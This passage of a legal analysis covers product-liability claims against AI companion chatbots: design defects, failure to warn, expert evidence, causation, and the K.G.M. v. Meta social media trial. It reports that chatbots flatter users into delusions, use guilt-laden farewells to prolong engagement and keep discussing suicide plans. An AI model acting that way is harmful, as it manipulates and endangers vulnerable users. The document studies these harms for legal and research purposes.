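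If the evidence cannot show whether the missing prompt would have prevented 5 or 20 percent of the injuries, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. In a state that follows the Restatement, the plaintiff loses because he has not proved that the alternative design was better. In California the company loses, but only if the plaintiff has first shown that the missing prompt caused his own injury, which is very hard when the harm is diffuse. Even at 20 percent, four out of five harmed users would have been harmed anyway, so a typical user cannot show that the prompt would probably have protected him. A design can therefore fail the risk-utility test by a wide margin even though hardly anyone can sue over it successfully.

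### Behaviour that varies and that nobody specified

Barker's loader always lacked a roll bar, but a language model can respond differently to the same prompt, as *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) points out. A shocking transcript proves only that the model produced a reply once, and the developer can call it a fluke. To show a design defect, an expert would have to run similar conversations hundreds or thousands of times and report how often the harmful behaviour appears, preferably alongside the results for a safer model.

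The expert also needs the right version of the model. OpenAI says it made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year. Hebert's difficulties lasted from March to August 2025, so he used the model before, during and after the sycophantic update, and the defect may have been worse at some times than at others. Plaintiffs should ask early for an order requiring the company to preserve each version, its standing instructions and a record of when each user received it.

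A plaintiff might try to avoid the risk-utility test by calling a harmful reply a manufacturing defect, for which a company is liable without any weighing of benefits. *Barker* defines a manufacturing defect as a departure from the manufacturer's intended result or from other units of the same product. OpenAI says its rulebook for ChatGPT discourages sycophancy, so a sycophantic reply arguably departs from what the company intended. Courts will probably resist this argument because every copy of the model has the same tendency, though it is more plausible for a chatbot than for most software.

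It is also harder to prove that a company intended to foster dependence when training produces much of a model's behaviour without anyone writing a rule for it. GPT-4o could have learned to agree with a user's delusions without any engineer at OpenAI deciding that it should. This difficulty matters less in a negligence claim, where the plaintiff can attack the company's choice of training rewards and its failure to test the result. It should hardly matter at all in strict liability, since under *Barker* the jury evaluates the product rather than the maker's conduct. Gabison and Xian report that many scholars favour strict liability for AI failures partly because the systems are opaque. Users are poorly placed to detect a defect and usually can't correct one.

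Proving that a safer alternative design existed is a bigger problem. An engineer can draw a roll bar for a car, but nobody can be certain how a model would behave under different rewards without training it, which few plaintiffs could afford. Plaintiffs can instead compare the model with an earlier version or a competitor's, or propose changes outside the model, such as timers, memory settings and filters. OpenAI first responded to the April update by changing the model's standing instructions, and an expert could make a similar change at low cost if the court ordered access.

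### Failure to warn

A plaintiff who cannot prove a better design may still win on failure to warn. In California, a strict liability claim covers risks that ordinary consumers would not have recognised and that were known or knowable given the science available when the company distributed the product. A negligence claim requires that a reasonable company would have warned about the risk.

OpenAI's safety report on GPT-4o, published in August 2024, discussed emotional reliance and described early testers who seemed to be forming a bond with the model. By 2 May 2025, OpenAI had publicly linked sycophancy to "emotional over-reliance" and acknowledged that its research on the subject was not yet part of its launch process. For injuries after that date, it can hardly claim it was unaware of the risk. Claims over earlier injuries, including Adam Raine's death, depend more on internal documents.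 OpenAI also wrote that it had seen less use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice a year earlier, which helps its defence of the original launch. Evidence that OpenAI knew people became attached to the model also doesn't prove it knew the attachment harmed them.

According to McGuireWoods (2025), Zane Shamblin's parents claim that a warning would have made their son more sceptical and prompted him to get help from other people. Some states presume that people would have followed an adequate warning, but California's courts generally have not adopted that presumption. Warnings about dependence are hard to time. The divorced man would probably have ignored a notice about attachment when he signed up, before he was attached to anyone on the app, and a year later he would already have known what it warned about.

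People other than the user may be better able to act on a warning. The Raines argue that a warning would have let them monitor or prevent Adam's use, and a parent who is not attached to the chatbot can act on information that a dependent teenager dismisses. Allan Brooks has an unusually good case for a different reason, because he kept asking ChatGPT for a reality check and recovered once Gemini gave him one. His experience suggests that warnings could work better against false beliefs than against a habit the user already knows is bad for him.

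A reminder that the user is talking to an AI may do little, because most people who love a companion already know it is an AI. Knox and colleagues quote a user of the companion app Replika who wrote "I know this is an AI, a program", but also "My AI was real to me". He worried about what would become of her if he could no longer talk to her. A reminder would have repeated what he already knew. It might help someone who is confused, such as a young child or a person in a delusional state, though they may not believe it.

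In September 2025 a group of clinicians proposed a more useful message for people who express suicidal thoughts. The chatbot would tell them that it is not human and cannot provide the support they need, then direct them to someone they trust or to a crisis line. Even that may fail if the conversation continues. OpenAI says ChatGPT advised Adam to consult crisis resources more than a hundred times, according to *Raine v. OpenAI* on Kris Yotam's wiki. The company offers this as evidence that it acted responsibly, but his parents can reply that it should have tried something else much sooner.

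A warning also does not excuse a design that the company could reasonably have made safer. The Restatement's commentary gives removing a danger priority over warning about it, partly because users may be inattentive or not motivated enough to follow the warning. That reasoning applies well to dependent users. If a developer can stop its companion from pleading with people to stay, warning them that it may do so is not enough.

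## Proving that AI companions can cause dependence and lower wellbeing

A companion can be defective without having hurt anyone, so the divorced man must prove general causation before he proves that his own companion harmed him. In *Social Media Cases* (2025), a Los Angeles Superior Court ruling on expert witnesses, Judge Kuhl explained that general causation only requires a product to be capable of causing the harm "in the general population or in some subset of the population". The product need not be the only possible cause.

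### What judges require of an expert

Plaintiffs usually prove general causation through experts, but a judge first decides whether the jury may hear them. Federal judges follow *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), a case about a morning-sickness drug and birth defects. They ask, among other things, whether anyone can test the expert's theory, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often the method is wrong and whether the field accepts it. Since December 2023, Rule 702, the federal rule on experts, has expressly required the side offering an opinion to show that the opinion is more likely than not reliable.

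Under *Sargon v. University of Southern California* (2012), California judges exclude expert opinions that are speculative, rest on unsuitable material, or go beyond what the material supports. But judges must not choose between competing experts or settle a scientific controversy. Law360's *Social Media Giants Must Face Expert Testimony On Harm* (2025) compares the *Sargon* test to *Daubert*.

Kuhl discussed two appeal decisions that are useful to experts who have little research to draw on. In *Garner v. BNSF Railway* (2024), a son blamed diesel exhaust for his father's lymphoma. The trial judge excluded his experts because no study had linked the two. The appeal court reversed, reasoning that an expert may infer a cause from related evidence and that the first victims of a new hazard should not lose because research takes time. In *Onglyza Product Cases* (2023), an expert relied on a single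 clinical trial that had unexpectedly found more hospital admissions for heart failure among patients taking a diabetes drug. The researchers had warned that the finding could be a false alarm, and the expert had ignored other studies that found no link. The appeal court agreed that the jury should not hear his testimony.

### Why smoking was easier to study

In 1950, Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill compared 649 men who had lung cancer with 649 male patients who did not. Two of the men with cancer were non-smokers, compared with 27 of the others. Doll and Hill then followed about 40,000 British doctors and found that deaths from lung cancer rose with the number of cigarettes smoked. In 1964, the US Surgeon General reported that the average male smoker had nine to ten times a non-smoker's risk of lung cancer.

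The link between smoking and lung cancer was so strong that it was hard to attribute to some other cause. The statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that some people's genes might incline them both to smoke and to get cancer. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues replied in 1959 that a hidden cause could explain a ninefold risk only if it was at least nine times as common among smokers as among nonsmokers. Small effects are easier to explain this way. If companion users are slightly lonelier than other people, they may have been slightly lonelier before they started using companions.

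Hill later listed nine things to consider before treating an association as causal. They include the strength of the association, whether the supposed cause came first, whether more exposure brings more harm, and whether experiments support a causal link. Expert witnesses still use his list.

Researchers measure dependence and wellbeing mostly by asking people how they feel, and the answers can vary with mood or opinions about AI. This makes harm harder to establish than with lung cancer, a single disease that a pathologist can see under a microscope. Lonely people also seek out companions, so a simple comparison of users with non-users could make a companion look harmful even if it helped. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that in a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, about 90 percent were lonely, a much higher share than among comparable students.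 About 3 percent of those surveyed credited Replika with stopping their suicidal thoughts, though the survey cannot show what would have happened without it.

### Counts of distressed users

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that in a given week 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15 percent have conversations that explicitly indicate possible suicidal planning, and 0.15 percent show heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The company claimed 800 million weekly users, so these figures come to about 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people.

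OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of psychosis, suicidal thinking or attachment to ChatGPT, but did not compare them with similar people who don't use it. The estimates therefore don't show whether ChatGPT caused the psychosis or suicidal thinking, and many of these users would have been psychotic or suicidal anyway. People can't become attached to ChatGPT without using it, but attachment is not necessarily harmful.

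Complaints are even harder to turn into a rate. Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025), in *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, found 800 reviews accusing Replika of sexual harassment among 35,105 negative reviews on Google's app store. The reviews are good evidence that the problem exists, but annoyed users are more likely to write reviews, so the count is little help in estimating how often it happens or how much lasting harm it does.

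### A year with Character.AI

Surveys taken at one time cannot show whether loneliness or heavy use came first. *Chatbot Companionship* (2024) reports that people who used companions more had smaller social networks, but they might have withdrawn from their friends or had few to begin with. The survey found no significant direct link between session length and loneliness.

For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI in the United States and questioned 439 of them again about a year later. Heavy use in the first survey did not directly predict lower wellbeing in the second. The link was indirect, because heavy users tended to remain heavy users, and people using the app heavily at the time of the second survey reported lower wellbeing.

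This link was tiny. Someone who initially used the app more intensively than about five in six users would be expected to have wellbeing 0.03 standard deviations lower through continued use. Among 100 people ranked by wellbeing, that would move someone in the middle down about one place.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that AI companions displace human company, since heavier users spent less time with other people in person. But they asked about time with other people only in the second survey, when they also measured final use and wellbeing. If a user's friends moved away, he might see fewer people, feel worse and talk to his companion more, and the results would look the same. About 63 percent of the original participants also dropped out, and heavier users were less likely to return. The researchers adjusted for this, but no adjustment can fully recover what happened to the people who left.

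### What randomised trials have found

A randomised trial assigns chatbots by chance, so lonely people cannot sort themselves into one group. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to one of three kinds of conversation. On average, participants were slightly less lonely at the end but also socialised slightly less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes.

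Plaintiffs will probably emphasise that people who chatted longer each day became lonelier and more dependent. The effects were small, with coefficients of 0.03 on a loneliness scale from 1 to 4 and 0.10 on a dependence scale from 1 to 5. More importantly, participants chose how long to chat, so the result is only a correlation, even though it comes from a trial. The heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes a day, while the divorced man talks to his companion for more than ten times as long.

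The randomized comparisons count against blaming humanlike design. At the same level of use, people assigned the engaging voice were less dependent than people who typed, though this advantage faded with longer daily use. Adjusting for use may have distorted the comparison, because the voices led people to talk for longer.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing a design defect. The researchers altered the internal activity of Llama 3.1, an open model, to raise or lower its tendency to seek a relationship. They then assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to different versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

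The versions that sought a relationship made people sadder when conversations ended than the versions that avoided one, by 6 points out of 100. They also increased people's desire for future AI companionship by about as much. But the estimated effect on emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations, with a margin of error of ±0.05. This is good evidence that a month of brief chats with a warm chatbot does not, on average, do much more harm than a month with a cold one.

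Kirk and colleagues also found that in 23 percent of participants, sadness at parting from the chatbot grew while enjoyment of it fell, which they regard as a sign of dependency forming. They estimated that the relationship-seeking versions produced one extra case of this pattern for every 23 people, or one for every 11 when the conversations were also emotional. The cases were identified from questionnaire answers, not diagnosed. A company would also point out that the most relationship-seeking version produced less attachment than a moderate one, whereas heavier smoking causes more cancer.

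Some experiments have found benefits. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, Julian De Freitas and colleagues reported that talking to a companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person, and that the relief recurred over a week of daily use. Their findings don't show what a year of use would do. In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano reported on a trial in which they assigned 183 people to either chat with a companion or play word games every day for three weeks. The two groups did not differ overall in loneliness or social health, and the word games were more habit-forming. However, with about 90 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a modest effect.

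The evidence on manipulation is more direct. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues examined 1,200 farewells on six popular apps and found that roughly two in five of the companions' replies used tactics such as guilt or hints of something the user would miss. In their experiments, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye, such as the number of messages people sent, by up to 14 times. Curiosity and anger explained the increase better than enjoyment did. A jury could conclude that the tactics prolong conversations, but a few more minutes of chat is not an injury. Knox and colleagues propose that companions' traits may lead to isolation and lost autonomy, but they present these links as hypotheses for others to test.

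### How flattery could produce a delusion

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, studied a simulated user who reasons perfectly from the evidence but initially trusts the chatbot to be impartial. The user begins 50 percent sure of a false claim. In each of 100 rounds:

1. The user voices an opinion, which is more likely to be the false one the more she believes it.
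2. The chatbot receives two pieces of evidence, each with a 60 percent chance of pointing towards the truth.
3. An impartial chatbot reports one of them at random. A sycophantic chatbot reports whatever best supports the user's opinion, even if it has to make something up.
4. The user updates her belief.

Each report favouring the false claim multiplies the odds she gives it by 1.5, so the first raises her confidence from 50 to 60 percent. This makes her more likely to voice the false opinion and to receive more support for it. Once she has received 12 more reports for the claim than against it, she is over 99 percent sure, which Chandra and colleagues call a catastrophic spiral.

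In 10,000 conversations at each level of sycophancy, such spirals almost never happened with an impartial chatbot but happened half the time with a completely sycophantic one. Restricting the chatbot to true statements helped but did not solve the problem, because it could still select the truths that suited the user. Telling the user about sycophancy also helped, though she remained vulnerable. This result gives some support to a failure-to-warn claim, and also to the argument that a warning is not enough.

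A simulation can show that a mechanism is coherent, but not how often real people become deluded. Experiments by Myra Cheng and colleagues in 2025 provide some evidence from real people. Among 1,604 participants, those who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became surer that they were right and less willing to make peace. These effects are much milder than psychosis. The most direct evidence of psychosis is a collection of almost 300 cases, which Chandra and colleagues attribute to a support group called the Human Line Project. The collection has no comparison group.

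### How an average can hide serious harm

Suppose that 100 people use a companion for a month and researchers score their wellbeing out of 100. Ninety people enjoy the company and gain one point each. The other ten stop seeing their friends and lose nine points each. The gains and losses both total 90, so the average effect is zero. If the same proportions held across an app with ten million users, a million of them would be nine points worse off.

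A trial can also be too small to detect a rare harm. If a companion caused a psychotic episode in one user in 10,000, a trial with 2,028 participants would probably include no cases, but an app with ten million users would cause 1,000.

An average effect near zero is compatible with serious harm to a vulnerable group, but a harmless companion would produce the same average, so an expert needs separate evidence that such a group exists. Searching for one after the experiment is risky, because testing 20 unharmed subgroups at the usual 5% significance threshold should produce about one false positive. Fang and colleagues found that people who attach easily to others became lonelier, but they describe their analysis of personal traits as exploratory. An expert who relied on that result alone would repeat the mistake in *Onglyza*. A new experiment in which this group was specified in advance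 would be much more persuasive.

### How judges treated the social media experts

The social media rulings are the closest guide to how courts might treat expert witnesses in chatbot cases. According to Bloomberg Tax's *Social Media Judge Eyes Users’ Authority to Testify on Distress*, the companies argued that social media addiction is not a recognised diagnosis, that scientists do not agree on the cause of the alleged harms, and that no study isolates the effect of individual features. Judge Kuhl still allowed 10 of the plaintiffs' 11 experts on general causation to testify (Bronstad, 2025, *Judge Permits 10 Plaintiffs’ Experts to Testify in Social Media Addiction Cases*).

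One of them, Gary Goldfield, reviewed five years of meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, and then applied Hill's list. The companies complained that he had lumped different harms together. They cited a federal case over the painkiller acetaminophen, in which the judge criticised experts for mixing autism and ADHD with other disorders. Kuhl thought the comparison was weak because her plaintiffs alleged a wide range of mental harms, not just two disorders. But she did not let Goldfield testify about what the companies knew or should have known.

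In the federal cases, Judge Gonzalez Rogers also admitted much of the plaintiffs' evidence on causation. Hollingsworth LLP's *The Social Media MDL Shows Why Rule 702 Must Be Properly Enforced* (2026) criticises her for this, arguing that some courts let juries decide questions of reliability that a judge should decide. But in March 2026 she also excluded three opinions from two of the defendants' experts, so they could not tell the first federal jury that social media does not harm children, according to Daily Journal's *Defense experts barred in federal social media addiction trial* (2026). Other federal judges may be less generous to plaintiffs. That same month, the judge in a case about toxic metals in baby food excluded some of the parents' evidence on general causation, according to Mealey's *Causation Experts Limited In MDL Alleging Toxins In Baby Food* (2026).

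Plaintiffs' experts in chatbot cases have far fewer studies to cite than Goldfield had. In California they can cite *Garner* to argue that there will always be few studies of a new product, but they need to address the research trials that found no harm. They should also treat psychosis, dependence and loneliness separately, because the evidence for each differs greatly. Their main advantage is that researchers can change one trait of a chatbot while holding the rest fixed, as Kirk and colleagues did. This answers the objection that no study isolates the effect of a single feature.

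Some users might need less expert testimony. Kuhl noted that juries can set damages for emotional distress without it. At a hearing in October 2025, a lawyer for the companies insisted that only experts could testify about medical causes. She asked how to distinguish a distressed person who sees a doctor from one who doesn't, according to Bloomberg Government's *New Social Media Company Documents Revealed as Case Nears Trial*. Letting users describe the causes of their own distress would make small claims cheaper, though users may be wrong about those causes.

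### Which claims could reach a jury now

Even if a judge admits an expert's opinion, the plaintiff can lose before trial if the evidence as a whole is too weak. The following estimates account for both requirements and assume a careful expert.

| Claim about what companions can do | California courts | Federal courts |
|---|---|---|
| A relationship-seeking design can increase attachment | Likely | Likely |
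| Manipulative farewells can keep people chatting | Likely | Likely |
| Sycophancy can strengthen a mistaken belief | Likely | Likely |
| Sycophancy can contribute to psychosis in a vulnerable user | Probably | Uncertain |
| Long, heavy use can cause harmful dependence | Probably | Uncertain |
| Heavy use can lower wellbeing without causing illness | Uncertain | Unlikely |
| Companions make the average user worse off | Unlikely | Unlikely |

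The evidence is strongest for effects on feelings and behaviour that courts do not treat as injuries. To argue that an AI companion caused psychosis or dependence, an expert would have to combine short trials, a plausible mechanism and reports from individual users. A California court could admit that testimony under *Garner*, but a strict federal judge could find too large a gap between the studies and the conclusion.

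The claim that matters most for diffuse harm is that companions lower wellbeing. Its best support is the year-long survey, which found a tiny effect that might run in the opposite direction. A year-long trial with a group that did not use companions and a plan to examine heavy users separately could provide stronger evidence. Until someone runs one, a developer would also struggle to prove that years of heavy use are safe.

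## Proving that a companion harmed a particular user

Even if a jury accepts that AI companions can cause depression, a divorced man who sues over his depression still has to prove that his companion caused it. His divorce is an obvious alternative explanation, and he would probably have had some bad months even without the app.

### The legal tests of causation

Most courts start with but-for causation, which asks whether the injury would have happened without the defendant's wrong. The wrong need not be the only cause. Suppose a man going through a divorce used a companion that asked him to stay when he tried to say goodnight, and he became depressed. If the divorce and the companion together caused his depression, and neither would have been enough alone, both are but-for causes. As with design defects, the court compares the companion with a safer one. If he would have become just as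 ill with an app that let him say goodnight, the companion's requests to stay did not cause his illness.

The but-for test produces a strange result when either of two causes would have been enough to cause the harm. If two careless campers start fires that merge and burn down a house, each can say that the house would have burned anyway. Courts developed the "substantial factor" test partly for such cases, and California now uses it in most injury claims. The state's standard jury instruction defines a substantial factor as one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm and that is more than remote or trivial. Judges usually add that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it, so the but-for test normally still applies. Even so, jurors may find it easier to agree that a companion contributed to a plaintiff's depression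 than to picture the plaintiff's life without the companion.

Courts also refuse to hold defendants liable for remote consequences, a limit called proximate cause. Suppose the companion keeps the man up until 3 a.m., he oversleeps, and he is hurt when a tree falls on the later bus he takes. He would not have been on that bus without the companion, but no court would hold the developer liable, because falling trees are not among the risks that make a companion dangerous. Depression and lost friendships are much more predictable, so proximate cause is mainly a problem in cases about deaths.

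### Turning a risk into a probability

Research usually shows how much a product raises the risk of an illness across many people, while a court has to decide about one person. Suppose that in a year 100 of every 1,000 people who don't use companions become depressed, compared with 130 of every 1,000 similar people who do. The relative risk (RR) is 130/100, or 1.3. If companions cause the whole difference, they account for 30 of the 130 cases, so a depressed user picked at random has a 30/130 chance of owing the illness to a companion. The general formula is:

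Probability of causation = (RR − 1) / RR

| Relative risk | Calculation | Probability of causation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.3 / 1.3 | 23% |
| 2 | 1 / 2 | 50% |
| 4 | 3 / 4 | 75% |
| 10 | 9 / 10 | 90% |

The last row is roughly the figure for smoking and lung cancer.

A plaintiff must show that the product more likely than not caused the harm, so if he has only statistical evidence, he needs a relative risk above 2. When the *Daubert* case returned to the Ninth Circuit in 1995, the court required the families to show that the morning-sickness drug had more than doubled the risk of birth defects, which their experts could not do.

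The rule that relative risk must exceed 2 works badly when harm is spread across many users. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 users would become depressed without a companion. At a relative risk of 1.3, companions cause 30 more cases, and the developers pay for none of them. At 2.1, the developers pay for all 210 cases, including the 100 that would have happened anyway.

Lawyers dispute the rule mainly because plaintiffs usually have some evidence about themselves. The figure of 23 percent is an average, and it could hide large differences between users. Suppose companions quadruple the risk of depression for one user in ten and do nothing to the other nine. The average relative risk is still 1.3, but if a user in the vulnerable tenth becomes depressed, there is a 75 percent chance that the companion caused it. Evidence about the plaintiff's history can help show which group he belongs to. The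 formula also counts only extra cases, so it misses the harm to someone who would eventually have become depressed anyway but did so three years earlier because of a companion.

Courts have given individual evidence varying weight. In 2002 the Ninth Circuit declined to make people exposed to radiation from the Hanford nuclear site show that it had doubled their risk, partly because scientists already knew that radiation causes cancer. In *Cooper v. Takeda* (2015), a California appeals court restored a $6.5 million verdict for a former smoker who blamed a diabetes drug for his bladder cancer. The court held that his expert did not have to rule out every other possible cause. But some of the studies the expert relied on had found more than double the usual risk.

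*Garner*, the diesel exhaust case, is more useful to companion plaintiffs. According to the Los Angeles Superior Court's ruling on the social media experts, the expert in *Garner* estimated that exposure like the father's would cause between 2,864 and 3,875 extra cancers per million people. That is an added risk of less than half of one percent, while about two in five Americans develop cancer in their lifetime. The appeals court still let the expert testify that the exhaust had probably contributed to the father's lymphoma.

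Most studies of companions report small average changes in questionnaire scores, so plaintiffs have no relative risk near 2 to cite. They will have to rely heavily on evidence about the individual user.

### K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube

*K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms*, the first US social media addiction case to reach a verdict, is the best guide to how a jury treats such evidence. The plaintiff, whom her lawyers called Kaley, was 20 at the trial in early 2026. She had started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9. She testified that notifications gave her a "rush" and that she could not keep to the limits she set herself (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *20-year-old claiming social media addiction in landmark trial*). She opened several accounts to like her own posts and used filters on almost all her Instagram photos.

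When Kaley was 13, a trainee therapist named Victoria Burke diagnosed her with an anxiety disorder, then changed the diagnosis to social phobia and body dysmorphic disorder, a preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance. Kaley also blamed the apps for depression and suicidal thoughts.

Meta had a strong rival explanation for Kaley's distress. *Social media addiction trial takes new turn with therapist's testimony* (Interaksyon, 2026) quotes Meta's lawyer as saying that her health records described verbal and physical abuse. Other children had also bullied her. Under cross-examination, she agreed that her mother had been abusive around the time she was harming herself. Nearly 20 times, Meta's lawyer showed her a 2025 deposition that contradicted her answers, many of them about how far her family had affected her mental health. No doctor had diagnosed her with a social media addiction,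 and Kaley said she hadn't raised it with them because she was afraid they would tell her to give up the apps.

The clinicians who had treated Kaley gave her claim only modest support. Burke called social media a "contributing factor" but had never assessed how long Kaley spent on it each day. Daily Journal's *Therapist says social media not primary cause of teen's mental health issues* (2026) reported that another therapist had seen her for years without concluding that either app was a root cause. A psychiatrist put most of the blame on family conflict.

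The paid experts disagreed more sharply. Kara Bagot, a psychiatrist who specialises in adolescent addiction, testified for Kaley over four days, according to Luciano-Adams's *Social Media Is Changing Children’s Brains, Expert Testifies in Trial* (2026). Anna Lembke of Stanford said that about 40 percent of patients at the university's adolescent recovery clinic now have a social media addiction, as California Insider's *Defense Pushes Back on Plaintiff’s Addiction Narrative in Landmark Social Media Trial* reported. That figure is evidence that the condition exists, but not that Kaley had it. The companies' psychiatrist, who interviewed Kaley for three hours and read more than 200 medical records, blamed trauma and genetics. She thought Kaley had used the apps to cope and would probably have had the same struggles without them, according to Daily Journal's *Defense expert says plaintiff used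 social media as coping tool* (2026).

YouTube relied more on its usage data. Over the previous five years, Kaley had watched an average of about 29 minutes a day, including just over a minute of its short videos. But that period began when she was about 15, so the figures don't cover her use as a young child.

In Los Angeles Superior Court's *Minute Order* (2025), Judge Kuhl rejected the companies' attempt to end the case before trial, and her reasons were generous to plaintiffs. For Snapchat, she held that a jury could find causation because Kaley had used the app and Bagot believed that its features could cause harms like hers. That comes close to accepting exposure and general causation as proof of specific causation. For the other apps, Kuhl also cited Kaley's testimony, for example that TikTok's endless scrolling interfered with her sleep. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, objected that Kaley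 had been unwell before she joined, but Kuhl let the jury decide whether the app had made her worse.

TikTok and Snap settled before the trial. Kaley's remaining claims were for negligence, so the jury did not have to decide whether Instagram and YouTube were products. Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026) had seven questions, and the jurors answered the same seven about YouTube:

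1. Was the company negligent in designing or operating the platform?
2. Was this negligence a substantial factor in causing harm to K.G.M.?
3. Did the company know, or should it have known, that the platform was likely to be dangerous when a minor used it in a foreseeable way?
4. Did it know, or should it have known, that users would not realise this?
5. Did it fail to give an adequate warning?
6. Would a reasonable company have given a warning or safety instructions?
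7. Was the failure to warn a substantial factor in causing harm to K.G.M.?

After more than 40 hours of deliberation, ten jurors voted for Kaley on every question and two voted for the companies (Schulze and Leib, 2026, *Jury decides YouTube, Meta should pay $6 million in damages*). California requires nine of twelve votes in civil cases, so she would have had no verdict if two more jurors had doubted causation. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and, because it found that the companies had acted with malice, another $3 million in punitive damages. It assigned 70 percent of the responsibility to Meta and 30 percent to YouTube, making their shares $4.2 million and $1.8 million.

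The wording of the second question probably helped Kaley, because the form referred only to "harm" and jurors did not have to specify which of her conditions the apps had caused. Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Pivot in Addiction Trial to Accuser’s History* (2026) quotes Meta's spokeswoman as saying that the jury's only task was to decide whether Kaley's struggles "would have existed without Instagram". But a juror could believe that she would have been anxious anyway and still think that Instagram had made the anxiety worse.

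On 9 June, Kuhl rejected Meta's Section 230 argument, refused to order a new trial, and let the jury's findings on causation and warnings stand. She also upheld the punitive damages, citing evidence that Meta had consciously disregarded the safety of minors, according to Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Denies Meta and Google’s Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026). The center represents Kaley and chose which passages to quote, but MLex's *California judge declines to overturn social media addiction verdict* (2026) also reported that Kuhl found "ample evidence" for the verdict.

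Both companies filed notices of appeal in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). They may argue that the evidence linking design features to Kaley's injuries was too weak. But appeals courts normally defer to juries on disputed facts, so the companies probably have a better chance with their legal arguments about Section 230 and free speech.

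### The Los Angeles cases that settled

A second verdict would have helped show whether Kaley's was typical, but a trial planned for July never took place. TikTok, YouTube and Snap settled, and the plaintiff then dropped the case against Meta. In the next planned trial, one jury was to hear the cases of an 18-year-old from Mississippi and a 16-year-old from Illinois, who blamed the apps for depression, anxiety and eating disorders.

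TikTok and YouTube settled with the plaintiffs weeks before the trial. Meta settled on 30 October 2026, during jury selection, leaving Snap as the only defendant, according to Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*. Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026) reported that Snap settled on 2 November, so the jury never reached a verdict. The terms are confidential.

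In *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?* (Bansal, 2026), the law professor Gregory Dickinson says that social media companies have decent defences on causation because it is hard for a plaintiff to show that a specific feature harmed her. But he thinks this is a subtle argument for unpopular companies to make to a jury, so they settle even cases they might win. Goldman points out in the same article that such settlements defeat the purpose of a bellwether trial. Chatbot plaintiffs therefore have only one close verdict to cite, and they don't know how much the companies paid to avoid others.

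### What chat logs change

Companion users often have a dated record of every message, which shows how long they talked, what the companion replied and what they did next. A smoker with lung cancer, by contrast, has to recall how many cigarettes he smoked decades ago. Kaley's lawyers had to reconstruct her childhood from photographs, usage data and memory, and her account changed between her deposition and the trial.

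This makes it much easier to establish the order of events. If the divorced man's log shows that he began cancelling dinners only after his use had risen to four hours a night, the developer will struggle to argue that loneliness came first. A sudden change in his use soon after a model update would also be informative, especially if nothing else in his life changed that week.

The developer's records of other users could be even more valuable. Software companies often test a feature by giving it to a randomly chosen group. If a developer used this method to test prompts urging users to stay, it ran a randomised trial that may have been far larger than any academic one. Plaintiffs should ask for the results and for a record of which group they were in.

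Chat logs can also help the defence. People confide in companions about their marriages, debts and childhoods, so a log may show more of the other possible causes of the harm than any medical file. In its answer to the Raines' lawsuit, OpenAI said Adam Raine's chats described suicidal thoughts from years before he used ChatGPT. His log also contains ChatGPT's referrals to crisis resources, and a jury should look at what followed each one. If the chatbot mentioned a crisis line and then kept discussing the user's suicide plans for another hour, the referral is weak evidence for the defence.

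Chat logs normally start when the user installs the app, so they contain no direct record of the user's mental state before then, though the first week of messages may be a reasonable substitute. Users also exaggerate, invent things and play roles. The logs don't show whether a user spent evenings away from the app with friends or alone. A complaint that quotes 20 alarming messages out of 50,000 may be very misleading, so both sides need the whole record.

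### When the user has died by suicide

Courts traditionally treated suicide as the dead person's own voluntary act, which broke the chain of causation. In *Scheffer v. Railroad Company* (1881), a passenger hurt in a train collision became mentally disturbed and took his own life eight months later. The US Supreme Court held that the railroad was not liable, because nobody could have expected the collision to lead to his suicide.

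Courts have long recognized two exceptions. The first is that a defendant can be liable if its negligence caused a mental illness so severe that the person could not resist the impulse to commit suicide. A California appeal court accepted this exception in *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), and would hold defendants who intended to cause serious distress liable even if the person understood what he was doing. The second is that hospitals and jails can be liable for failing to protect someone in their care whom they know to be at risk.

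Many courts now simply ask whether the suicide was foreseeable. Similarly, under the Restatement (Third), the suicide does not excuse the defendant if the risk of suicide is part of what made the defendant's conduct careless. Both approaches are much better for the families, whose main complaint is that a chatbot handled suicidal users badly.

In California, developers can cite *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), in which the state's supreme court held that church counsellors had no duty to prevent the suicide of a young man they had been advising. A companion developer could argue that its chatbot had even less responsibility than a pastor. But the case concerned a failure to help, while many of the families suing developers allege that a chatbot encouraged the death.

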